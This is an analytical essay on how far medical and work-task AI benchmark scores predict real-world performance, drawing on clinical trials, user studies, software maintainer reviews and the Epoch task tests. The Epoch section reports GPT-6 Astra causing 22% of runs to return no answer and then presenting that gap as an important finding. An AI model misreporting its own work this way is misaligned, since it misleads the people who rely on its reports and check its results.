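Gu and colleagues first removed the images from the questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. The drop on the *JAMA* questions was small partly because a good doctor could also answer many of them from the text. They therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing should score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image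 and 37.7% without it.

To find out where the extra 18 points came from, the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. If GPT-5 had been using medical knowledge about the case, this should have made the question easier. Instead, its score without the image fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing, so the clue must have been in the original set of options. The model may have memorised the published question, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct when they appear alongside those particular wrong options. With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%, as expected if the model can use the image.

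GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without the images, the lowest in the group, because it usually refused to answer. A patient would want a model to refuse to diagnose from a missing scan, but ordinary accuracy scoring counts that refusal as an error and gives credit for a lucky guess.

Some of the other tests are less convincing than Gu and colleagues suggest. When GPT-5 answered without the image, shuffling the answer options lowered its score by 5.7 percentage points, which they interpret as reliance on superficial patterns. When it had the image, shuffling raised its score by 4.6 points, which they attribute largely to chance. But the loss was only ten correct answers out of 175 and the gain was eight, so if chance can explain the gain, it may well explain most of the loss.

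In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as a sign that models link familiar images to familiar answers. That may partly explain the drop, but a model that had only memorised the original answers would have got almost every altered question wrong, and GPT-5 got about half right. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

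Their results justify doubts about what a score on these questions measures, but they don't show that the models have no medical understanding. Gu and colleagues report that newer models did better than older ones even under the harder conditions. The models they tested have since had several successors, which could score quite differently on the same tests.

### Making the cases less tidy

Another stress test keeps all the necessary facts and adds the kind of misleading details patients often give. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite Chinese diagnostic cases. They added a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis, a distracting medical history, irrelevant information or a misplaced symptom, then rephrased the case in a layperson's words. The person with the tight chest might now write, "It's probably my reflux again. What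 can I take for it?"

GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy fell from 73.8% on the ordinary cases to 67.7% on the rewritten ones, averaged over its first, first three and first five suggestions. Across the models tested, the relative decline ranged from about 8% to 15%. Two earlier methods, which mostly reworded questions or added general noise, had smaller effects. One slightly raised most models' scores and the other lowered them by up to 7%. The misleading clinical details therefore seem to matter more than unfamiliar wording, which probably doesn't explain the decline on its own.

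A loss of six points is modest, and the rewritten cases are still artificial because language models wrote them. A planted self-diagnosis may also occasionally make another answer more reasonable. Still, the decline shows that part of the score depends on someone having tidied the case beforehand.

The gap can be much wider on text from actual medical practice. BRIDGE, a benchmark from Mass General Brigham, uses health records, case reports and consultations between patients and doctors. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that leading models score around 92 on medical examinations but at most 44.8% on BRIDGE. The two scores come from different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from an examination to a hospital. A model might diagnose well but do badly at extracting details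 from a disorganised note, for example. Still, the BRIDGE score is more informative for anyone who plans to use a model on hospital records.

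## Do benchmark scores predict results with real users and patients?

One way to check whether test scores matter outside the test is to see how candidates do afterwards. The Canadian study did this for doctors and found that their exam scores helped predict later complaints. Such evidence is scarce for AI, and the most direct attempt to collect it used multiple-choice questions rather than rubric-graded ones.

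### Matching exam questions to hospital patients

Alaa and colleagues took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten notes in which a physician had listed the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. A question with the answer "unstable angina", for example, would lead to ten patients whose doctors had written down unstable angina. The models then tackled both the exam questions and the matching real cases. The researchers calculated

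$$\alpha = P(\text{right on a real case} \mid \text{right on the matching MedQA question})$$

α would be close to 1 if exam answers predicted practice perfectly, and would equal the model's overall accuracy on real cases if they predicted nothing. For GPT-4, α was 0.29 and overall accuracy was 0.28. For Llama 3, they were 0.56 and 0.48. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct benchmark answer does not strongly predict a correct decision about a similar patient.

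Their comparison makes the link look weaker than it is, because overall accuracy already includes the cases that match the questions a model got right. It is more informative to compare those cases with the ones that match the questions it got wrong. Let *m* be the model's MedQA accuracy, *R* its overall accuracy on real cases, and β its accuracy on real cases whose matching question it got wrong. Then

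$$R = m\alpha + (1-m)\beta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{R - m\alpha}{1-m}$$

The last column of the table shows the results of applying this formula to the published figures, assuming that *R* and α cover the same set of matched cases. Rounding could shift the results by a few points.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, MedQA right (α) | Real cases, MedQA wrong (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
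| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

Four of the seven models were much more likely to be right about real patients when they had answered the matching MedQA question correctly. Biomerge, for instance, got 49% of these cases right when it had answered the question correctly and 19% when it had not. MedQA therefore seems to show which topics some models know, but it is a poor guide to how often they will be right, because no model reached 50% on the real cases. It also didn't identify the best model. PMY MedLlama had the highest MedQA score but got only 36% of the real cases right, while Llama 3 had the second-lowest MedQA score and did best on the real cases.

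The experiment has several limitations. The models are old, and most are little-known entries from a public leaderboard. MedQA lists possible answers, but a hospital note does not. The models' MedQA scores fell as the number of options grew, so part of the drop on real cases may come from the change of format. The matching was also rough because two people with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms. Alaa and colleagues suggest that researchers and clinicians develop a better standard of similarity. The answer counted as correct for a real case was the one the physician had written down, which could be wrong.

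GPT-4's 28% on the real notes is especially hard to interpret because GPT-4 often gave no answer, so the figure reflects both refusals and mistakes. The paper's text also reports that GPT-4 had the highest MedQA score, but its table puts PMY MedLlama first, by 75% to 71%.

No one appears to have published the same test for a rubric-graded benchmark. It would be harder to run, because a HealthBench conversation has no single answer to look up in a hospital's records. Such evidence is rare for medical benchmarks in general. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) assessed 56 of them in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and found only one that gave empirical evidence linking its scores to clinical performance. They relied on public papers, code and websites, so they would have missed any unpublished checks.

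### When members of the public use a chatbot

Even a model that diagnoses well from a hospital record may do little to help someone who has to describe their own symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet), or to use whatever they normally would at home.

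When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge, chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

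The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the whole scenario, partly because users left things out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

The second loss was larger. In roughly half of the conversations where the model had mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. They also listed fewer conditions than the models suggested, which gave them fewer chances to include a correct one.

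Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether ordinary benchmarks would have predicted these results. They found 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared each model's score on them with its users' results in the corresponding scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users were right less than 20% of the time.

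The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients, a common way to make benchmarks more realistic. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, their success at naming a condition was unrelated to people's success, and their success at choosing an action was weakly related to it. The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

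The study measured decisions about hypothetical illnesses, so nobody's health was at risk. Someone who is actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to describe them well. The researchers collected the data in late 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but don't know whether people would get better results using those models.

In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes from this study and related research that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The Oxford results support his advice better for diagnosis than for triage, because people with a chatbot chose where to seek care about as well as people without one.

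### When doctors use it

The early randomised trials gave mixed results on whether language models help doctors, who might be expected to benefit more than laypeople because they know which symptoms matter and can judge the suggestions they get. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' clinical reasoning. In a later trial, also led by Goh, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores to nearly the model's own level. That trial supplied the physicians for the management comparison in the *Science* study.

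A larger experiment, in which Goh was also a senior author, used a newer model and more realistic cases. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 electronic consultations in which generalist doctors had asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how far the benefit of each outweighed its harm. An answer's score combines precision (the share of its recommended actions that were appropriate) with recall (the share of appropriate actions that it recommended), and more serious errors count for more. Unlike the management rubric that Li criticised, this score falls when an answer adds harmful steps.

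In an updated version of the study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each, two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below the leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and when they used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the omitted suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced better results than either the physicians or the AI achieved.

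The difference was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

When the models answered alone, 2.9% to 24.6% of their answers could have caused severe harm, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which may help explain why the models' suggestions were useful to doctors who had forgotten something.

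GPT-5.4 scored highest on this benchmark with the researchers' prompt, and it helped physicians. The benchmark score therefore predicted the direction of the effect but overestimated how well a doctor using the model would do. The trial still measured a rubric score on a written plan, so it can't show whether patients would have recovered sooner.

### Hospital records and clinic patients

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, compared ten models' diagnoses with those doctors had made on the wards of a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received notes, laboratory results and scans for 300 patients. Pairs of specialists reviewed the same records and agreed on a diagnosis for each patient. A jury of three language models then rated every answer from 1 to 5 against the specialists' conclusions.

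The ten models averaged between 2.87 and 3.35 on an overall score for diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and safety, and the ward doctors averaged 2.50. These scores don't quite show that all ten models diagnose better than the doctors. The researchers chose 161 of the cases because the models disagreed with the ward, and ward notes often lacked a structured list of alternative diagnoses, which counts for a fifth of the score. A fairer comparison uses only the scores for the main diagnosis in the other 139 cases, which the researchers picked largely at random. Every model still scored higher than the ward on these cases, but GPT-5.1's lead shrank from 0.85 to 0.57 (3.45 against 2.88).

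The models also benefited from the doctors' work, since they read notes by people who had examined the patients. The AI had the same advantage in the *Science* study's emergency-department comparison. All three models on the jury were also among the ten being tested, although Bassett and colleagues found no sign that they favoured their own answers.

Specialists can also be wrong. Two senior panels reviewed the 20 cases in which the first specialists and the models disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the first specialists when graded against the senior panels' diagnoses. This is less surprising because the researchers chose the cases where specialist errors were most likely, and the result doesn't show that the models would outperform specialists on the other 280 cases.

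The study measured diagnostic quality and estimated the harm each diagnosis might have caused. It did not measure patients' outcomes, and the models' answers came too late to affect their care.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients described their problem to AMIE by text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched over a video link. The patients' doctors received the transcript and a list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, physicians reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and established a final diagnosis for each.

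| Correct or very close diagnosis | AMIE, clinic patients | AMIE, staged video consultations |
|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 56% | 91% |
| In the top three | 75% | 98% |

The second column comes from the AMIE examination with actors described earlier. The lower figures in the clinic suggest that diagnosis was easier in the staged consultations, though the comparison is indirect and the two studies used different versions of AMIE. Text chat alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because AMIE diagnosed about as accurately by text as by video in the examination. A more likely reason is that the staged cases were written so that a good conversation could reveal the answer, while some of the clinic patients needed tests they had not yet had.

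The clinic figures may also be somewhat too high. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. Many of those clinicians had already seen AMIE's list, and it may have influenced them.

Blinded physicians found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of their diagnostic lists, or in whether their treatment plans were appropriate and safe. The study had only 98 patients, so this doesn't establish that they were equally good. The doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective, a difference that a benchmark rewarding only correct steps would not detect. Neither the patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's plans.

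The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but an event that doesn't occur in 100 attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. The patients were also unlikely to need urgent intervention, because the study excluded anyone who needed emergency care, was known to be pregnant or had a mental health complaint. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

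### AI Consult in Kenya

The strongest evidence about patients' health comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a doctor, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks notes as the officer types them and flags possible mistakes. The officer doesn't have to decide to ask for help or write a question, which avoids one of the problems the Oxford participants had.

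Penda and OpenAI first compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in total. Independent physicians who rated visits found that clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

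| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Without the adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with and 585 without.

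The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit because so few treatments failed. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. This trial had fewer than half that number. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

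The results for medical records were much clearer. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate were over 70% higher with AI Consult. The experts were judging what the clinicians had written down, although a news release, NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), describes the result as an improvement in decisions. When the researchers looked at specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure received a diagnosis, they found no significant improvement. Some of these groups were small, so the researchers could have missed a real improvement.

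Clinicians often didn't act on the tool's advice. In 1,000 visits where it raised its most serious alert, experts judged 91.8% of its recommendations to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those visits and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28.4%. Much of the good advice therefore didn't reach patients, as also happened when physicians used GPT-5.4.

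A two-week follow-up would also miss some of the most important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Without the tool, the child might well have still seemed fine 14 days later. This is a single case, so it can't show how often the tool helps in this way.

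HealthBench scores would have been a poor guide to whether AI Consult was worth using. According to OpenAI, its later model o3 scored twice as high on HealthBench as GPT-4o. Yet clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors in the first study, when the tool ran on GPT-4o. A model with twice the score wouldn't necessarily prevent twice as many errors, particularly if clinicians ignored as much of its advice.

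### Why a few models can't settle the question

These studies show that a strong model can help in practice, but that people often get less from it than you would expect from its benchmark score. They don't show whether a model with a higher score would have helped more. To find out, researchers would have to test many models in the same setting and see whether the ones with higher scores produced better results. The AI Consult trial tested one model, and the Oxford study tested three.

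A correlation from so few models is almost meaningless. To estimate its uncertainty, statisticians convert the correlation *r* to another scale:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

where *n* is the number of models. They take 1.96 standard errors on either side of *z* and convert the two ends back. The table shows the result when the observed correlation between benchmark scores and results in practice is 0.6.

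| Number of models | 95% confidence interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With three models, the standard error is infinite. With seven, an apparently strong correlation of 0.6 is still compatible with no relationship at all.

The same uncertainty affects findings that a benchmark predicts nothing. Across the seven models that Alaa and colleagues tested, the correlation between MedQA scores and accuracy on real cases is −0.06, but the confidence interval runs from −0.78 to 0.73, which is consistent with MedQA ranking models well, badly or in reverse. Leaving out GPT-4, which refused often, changes the correlation to 0.18.

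Testing each model on more patients makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of models. Bassett and colleagues scored about 3,000 diagnoses, but these came from ten models made by four companies. Models from the same company also tended to succeed and fail on the same cases, so the ten models probably provide less information than ten unrelated ones would.

The Oxford study compared MedQA scores with users' results in 30 combinations of model and scenario. Its results are good evidence that a model's exam score on a condition doesn't predict how well people will do when they ask the model about that condition. They are much weaker evidence about whether people would do better with a higher-scoring model, because the study included only three models.

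Similar scores make the problem worse. Suppose that benchmark scores correlate 0.8 with results in practice across all models, from the weakest to the strongest. If researchers test only leading models, whose scores are a quarter as spread out, the expected correlation falls to

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{1-0.64+0.04}} \approx 0.32$$

where *u* is the spread of scores among the tested models divided by the spread among all models. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that results vary equally around it at every level. The benchmark is as good as before, but differences between the leading models' scores are now small compared with everything else that affects results, such as how clearly each model explains itself. With ten such models, researchers would probably fail to detect any correlation. A hospital choosing between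 two leading models a few points apart would therefore learn little from their scores, even if the benchmark were very good at separating strong models from weak ones.

Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores and users' results would only show that the benchmark ranks models correctly. Suppose three models score 50%, 60% and 70% on a rubric, and their users make the right decision 20%, 25% and 30% of the time. The correlation is 1, but a model's score is a poor estimate of how often its users are right. Whether 30% is good enough depends on how people would do without the model. In the Oxford study, people without a chatbot did at least as well as those with one. In Johannesburg, even the lowest-scoring model did better than the diagnoses patients had actually received.

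## How have other fields handled the gap between rubric scores and competence?

Computer marking of essays dates from the 1960s, when the American researcher Ellis Page built Project Essay Grade, a program that predicted teachers' marks from features a computer could count, such as an essay's length and punctuation. Page knew that these features didn't make an essay good, but he counted them because they correlated with good writing in ordinary essays.

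Later systems analysed much more of the text. In 2012 Shermis and Hamner compared nine of them on eight sets of American school essays and found that the programs generally agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other.

### Essays written to fool the grader

A program's agreement with human markers on ordinary essays doesn't show how it will mark unusual ones. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE postgraduate admissions test, tested this on its own essay-marking program, e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues told writing experts how the program worked and invited them to fool it. Two trained readers marked the same essays. The experts found it easier to get marks that were too high than marks that were too low. One of them wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times. E-rater gave the essay 6, the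 top mark, while the human readers marked it far lower.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One of its essays, about privacy, scored 5.4 out of 6 on a commercial marking system.

Neither experiment shows that honest students were getting the wrong marks. The features the programs measured were reasonable signs of quality when writers were trying to write well. But routine checks against human readers would barely detect empty text that gets high marks. Suppose a program's scores match human readers' scores on 80% of ordinary essays, and one essay in 200 is empty text that it always scores too high. Its overall agreement falls only to 79.6%.

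Testing companies responded by using the programs alongside people. For the GRE, ETS has had a human reader mark each essay and used e-rater as a check. If the two marks differ by more than a set amount, a second person reads the essay, and the candidate receives the average of the two human marks. An essay that repeats itself 37 times would almost certainly trigger the second reading. The software also flags off-topic, repetitive or unusually long essays. ETS researchers later developed a detector for BABEL essays, but such checks work only against tricks that someone has already thought of.

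In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) set a minimum weighted kappa of 0.70 between automated and human marks, and allowed it to fall no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers. They also asked for evidence beyond agreement, including how human and automated marks relate to outside measures such as other test scores. If the human marks predict students' later grades better than the program's marks do, the program has missed something, even if the kappa is high. Chen and colleagues found that medical benchmarks rarely compare their scores with outside measures.

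### Running the code instead of reading it

An essay grader can judge only the text, but some AI evaluations can check whether the work does what it is supposed to do. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original authors' code. They worked with the papers' authors to write rubrics containing 8,316 items in total. Each rubric is a tree that splits a broad goal, such as reproducing one experiment, into smaller goals until each item is specific enough to mark as met or not met. The score at each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it.

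Some items award points for writing the right code, others for code that runs, and others for results that match the paper's. Before marking, the evaluators run the submission on a fresh computer, so an agent can't earn the points for results by describing results it never obtained.

The total still lets points on some items make up for failure on others. Suppose a rubric gives 40% of its weight to writing the code, 20% to running it and 40% to matching the results. An agent that writes flawless code and never runs it scores 40% without having replicated anything. In practice, the agents did much better on the items about writing code than on those about running it or matching results.

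The best agent in the original study, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. These models are now very old, so their scores provide little evidence about current systems. The human result still helps interpret the scale, because it shows that experts scored far below 100% even with two days to work.

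Starace and colleagues also tested their AI grader on submissions that people had marked, and the best version had an F1 of 0.83. They acknowledge that 20 papers is a small sample, that the grader is less accurate than an expert, and that each rubric took an expert several days to write. Medical rubrics are shorter, but a hospital that wanted this much detail about its own work would need a similar amount of expert time.

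### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

Software offers a cleaner test of whether the gap comes from the benchmark items themselves, because a program can grade the answers, with no AI grader to misread them. SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether the patch fixes the problem. In a real project, a maintainer would also have to read the patch and agree to merge it into the main code.

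METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI patches for 95 of the problems, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores. The published counts imply that, before adjustment, maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

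The human patches show that part of the rejection rate comes from maintainers' tastes, or from standards that have changed since the projects accepted the originals. Without this comparison, a reader would probably conclude that nearly two thirds of the passing patches were bad. The adjustment is uncertain, because 68% of 47 patches is compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 81%. By a rough calculation, the gap would still be about 18 to 30 points across that range.

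Some patches failed on style or project conventions. Others passed every test but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. A hospital should worry most about the medical equivalent of the second group, an answer that satisfies the rubric items but is wrong for the patient.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises after getting comments, and better instructions might fix many of the style complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Acceptance appeared to be improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level and shrank when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

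Tests can also reject solutions that work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can happen because developers write tests to check one particular change. METR looked for such rejections and found them in only one of 27 problems, though a sample of that size can't rule out a rate as high as 19%. A rubric has the same flaw if it requires the experts' preferred drug when another drug would also work.

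### Comparing whole pieces of work

Another approach is to drop the rubric items and ask experts which of two finished products is better. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, does this for 44 occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the professionals who designed the tasks averaged 14 years' experience. The tasks call for products such as spreadsheets and slide decks. A professional and an AI each complete the same task, and other experts compare the results without knowing which is which. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, the comparison took about an hour per question.

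Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 429* that Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. A few months later GPT-5.2 reached 70.9%, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, which treats 50% as the score to beat.

But 50% isn't parity, because ties count in the AI's favour. If a share *t* of comparisons end in a tie and the two sides are equally good, each side wins (1 − *t*)/2 of the time. The AI's rate of wins and ties is then

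$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

The score counts ties as well as wins, so a model equal to the professionals would score 60% if 20% of comparisons were ties. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was therefore further behind the professionals than it appears, while GPT-5.2 was ahead of them unless more than about 42% of comparisons were ties.

A blind comparison can reward qualities that nobody thought to list, but it can also reward polish. One Useful Thing reports that the AI lost mainly because of poor formatting or failure to follow instructions exactly, and less often because of errors. Errors may have been rare, or an hour may not have been enough to find them. Experts also disagree about which product is better. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time when OpenAI tested an automated grader for these comparisons, and the grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

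Mercor, which supplies expert-made tasks to AI developers, wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval and compared models' scores on the two sets.

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model scored lower on the new tasks, which may be harder. But difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 went from last to first. Training may have fitted the other developers' models, or the other Claude models, more closely to the public tasks. Changing how experts judge the work doesn't protect a benchmark from this kind of fitting.

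AI models have succeeded much less often on larger pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients commissioned from freelancers, each with a brief and input files. A model succeeds when judges find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a 2.5% success rate for GPT-5.2, which had won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons. The best model listed, Fable 5, succeeded in 15.8% of projects. Both tests use nearly the same standard, so most of the difference presumably comes from the size and kind of the work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. The vignettes in clinical benchmarks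 are self-contained in much the same way.

### An employer marks the work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls building ever more complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to forecast the automation of jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, with roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, one attempt per task and no human help.

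In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still consider the task failed, because a manager would have rejected every product or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. The report might well have met the rubric items on structure and clarity, but it would have misled a reader who trusted it.

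The newest round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reached the same conclusion in November. None of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard for an Epoch employee.

The verdict is more informative than the percentage, but it may be too harsh for two reasons. First, Hong and colleagues treat 100% as the point at which Epoch could hand a task over to AI, but human work also goes back for revision. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of patches that were good enough for the original projects, and physicians' answers missed most of the items in the Chinese benchmark. Scoring Epoch's staff on the same rubrics would show how demanding 100% is. Second, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that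 step. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, its results will continue to show AI falling short on those that remain.

### Can experts write down what they know?

When Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart, Epoch's staff could easily say what was wrong with it, but they may not have been able to write a rubric item in advance that would catch every chart like it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. A doctor may sense that a patient with a tight chest is seriously ill before being able to say why. If much of clinical skill is this hard to put into words, a rubric will leave that part out no matter how many physicians write the items.

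Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of expert and public judgement written criteria miss. They collected 2.8 million texts and real decisions about them, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project merged and which stories readers voted for. For each of 42 tasks, they compared a model given only a text's scores on written criteria with a model given both the scores and the text. They measured how often each model ranked a text that people had chosen above one they hadn't. Random guessing would be right half the time.

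For votes on short stories, the criteria gave 0.665 and the full text 0.792. The criteria therefore captured

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5} \approx 57\%$$

of what the full model could predict. In software, mathematics, journalism and law, Spangher and colleagues put the share at 85% or more overall, though it was lower on some individual tasks. For fiction, humour and academic peer review it was between 61% and 85%.

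Defenders of rubrics can argue that these criteria weren't good enough, and the same data partly support them. With 144 criteria for the stories instead of 8, the criteria-only model's accuracy rose from 0.607 to 0.665, which raises the share from 37% to 57%. Much of what METR's maintainers complained about would also be easy to write down as criteria. The written criteria that best predict whether a project merges a change include whether the change has a single purpose and whether its description explains what it does and why.

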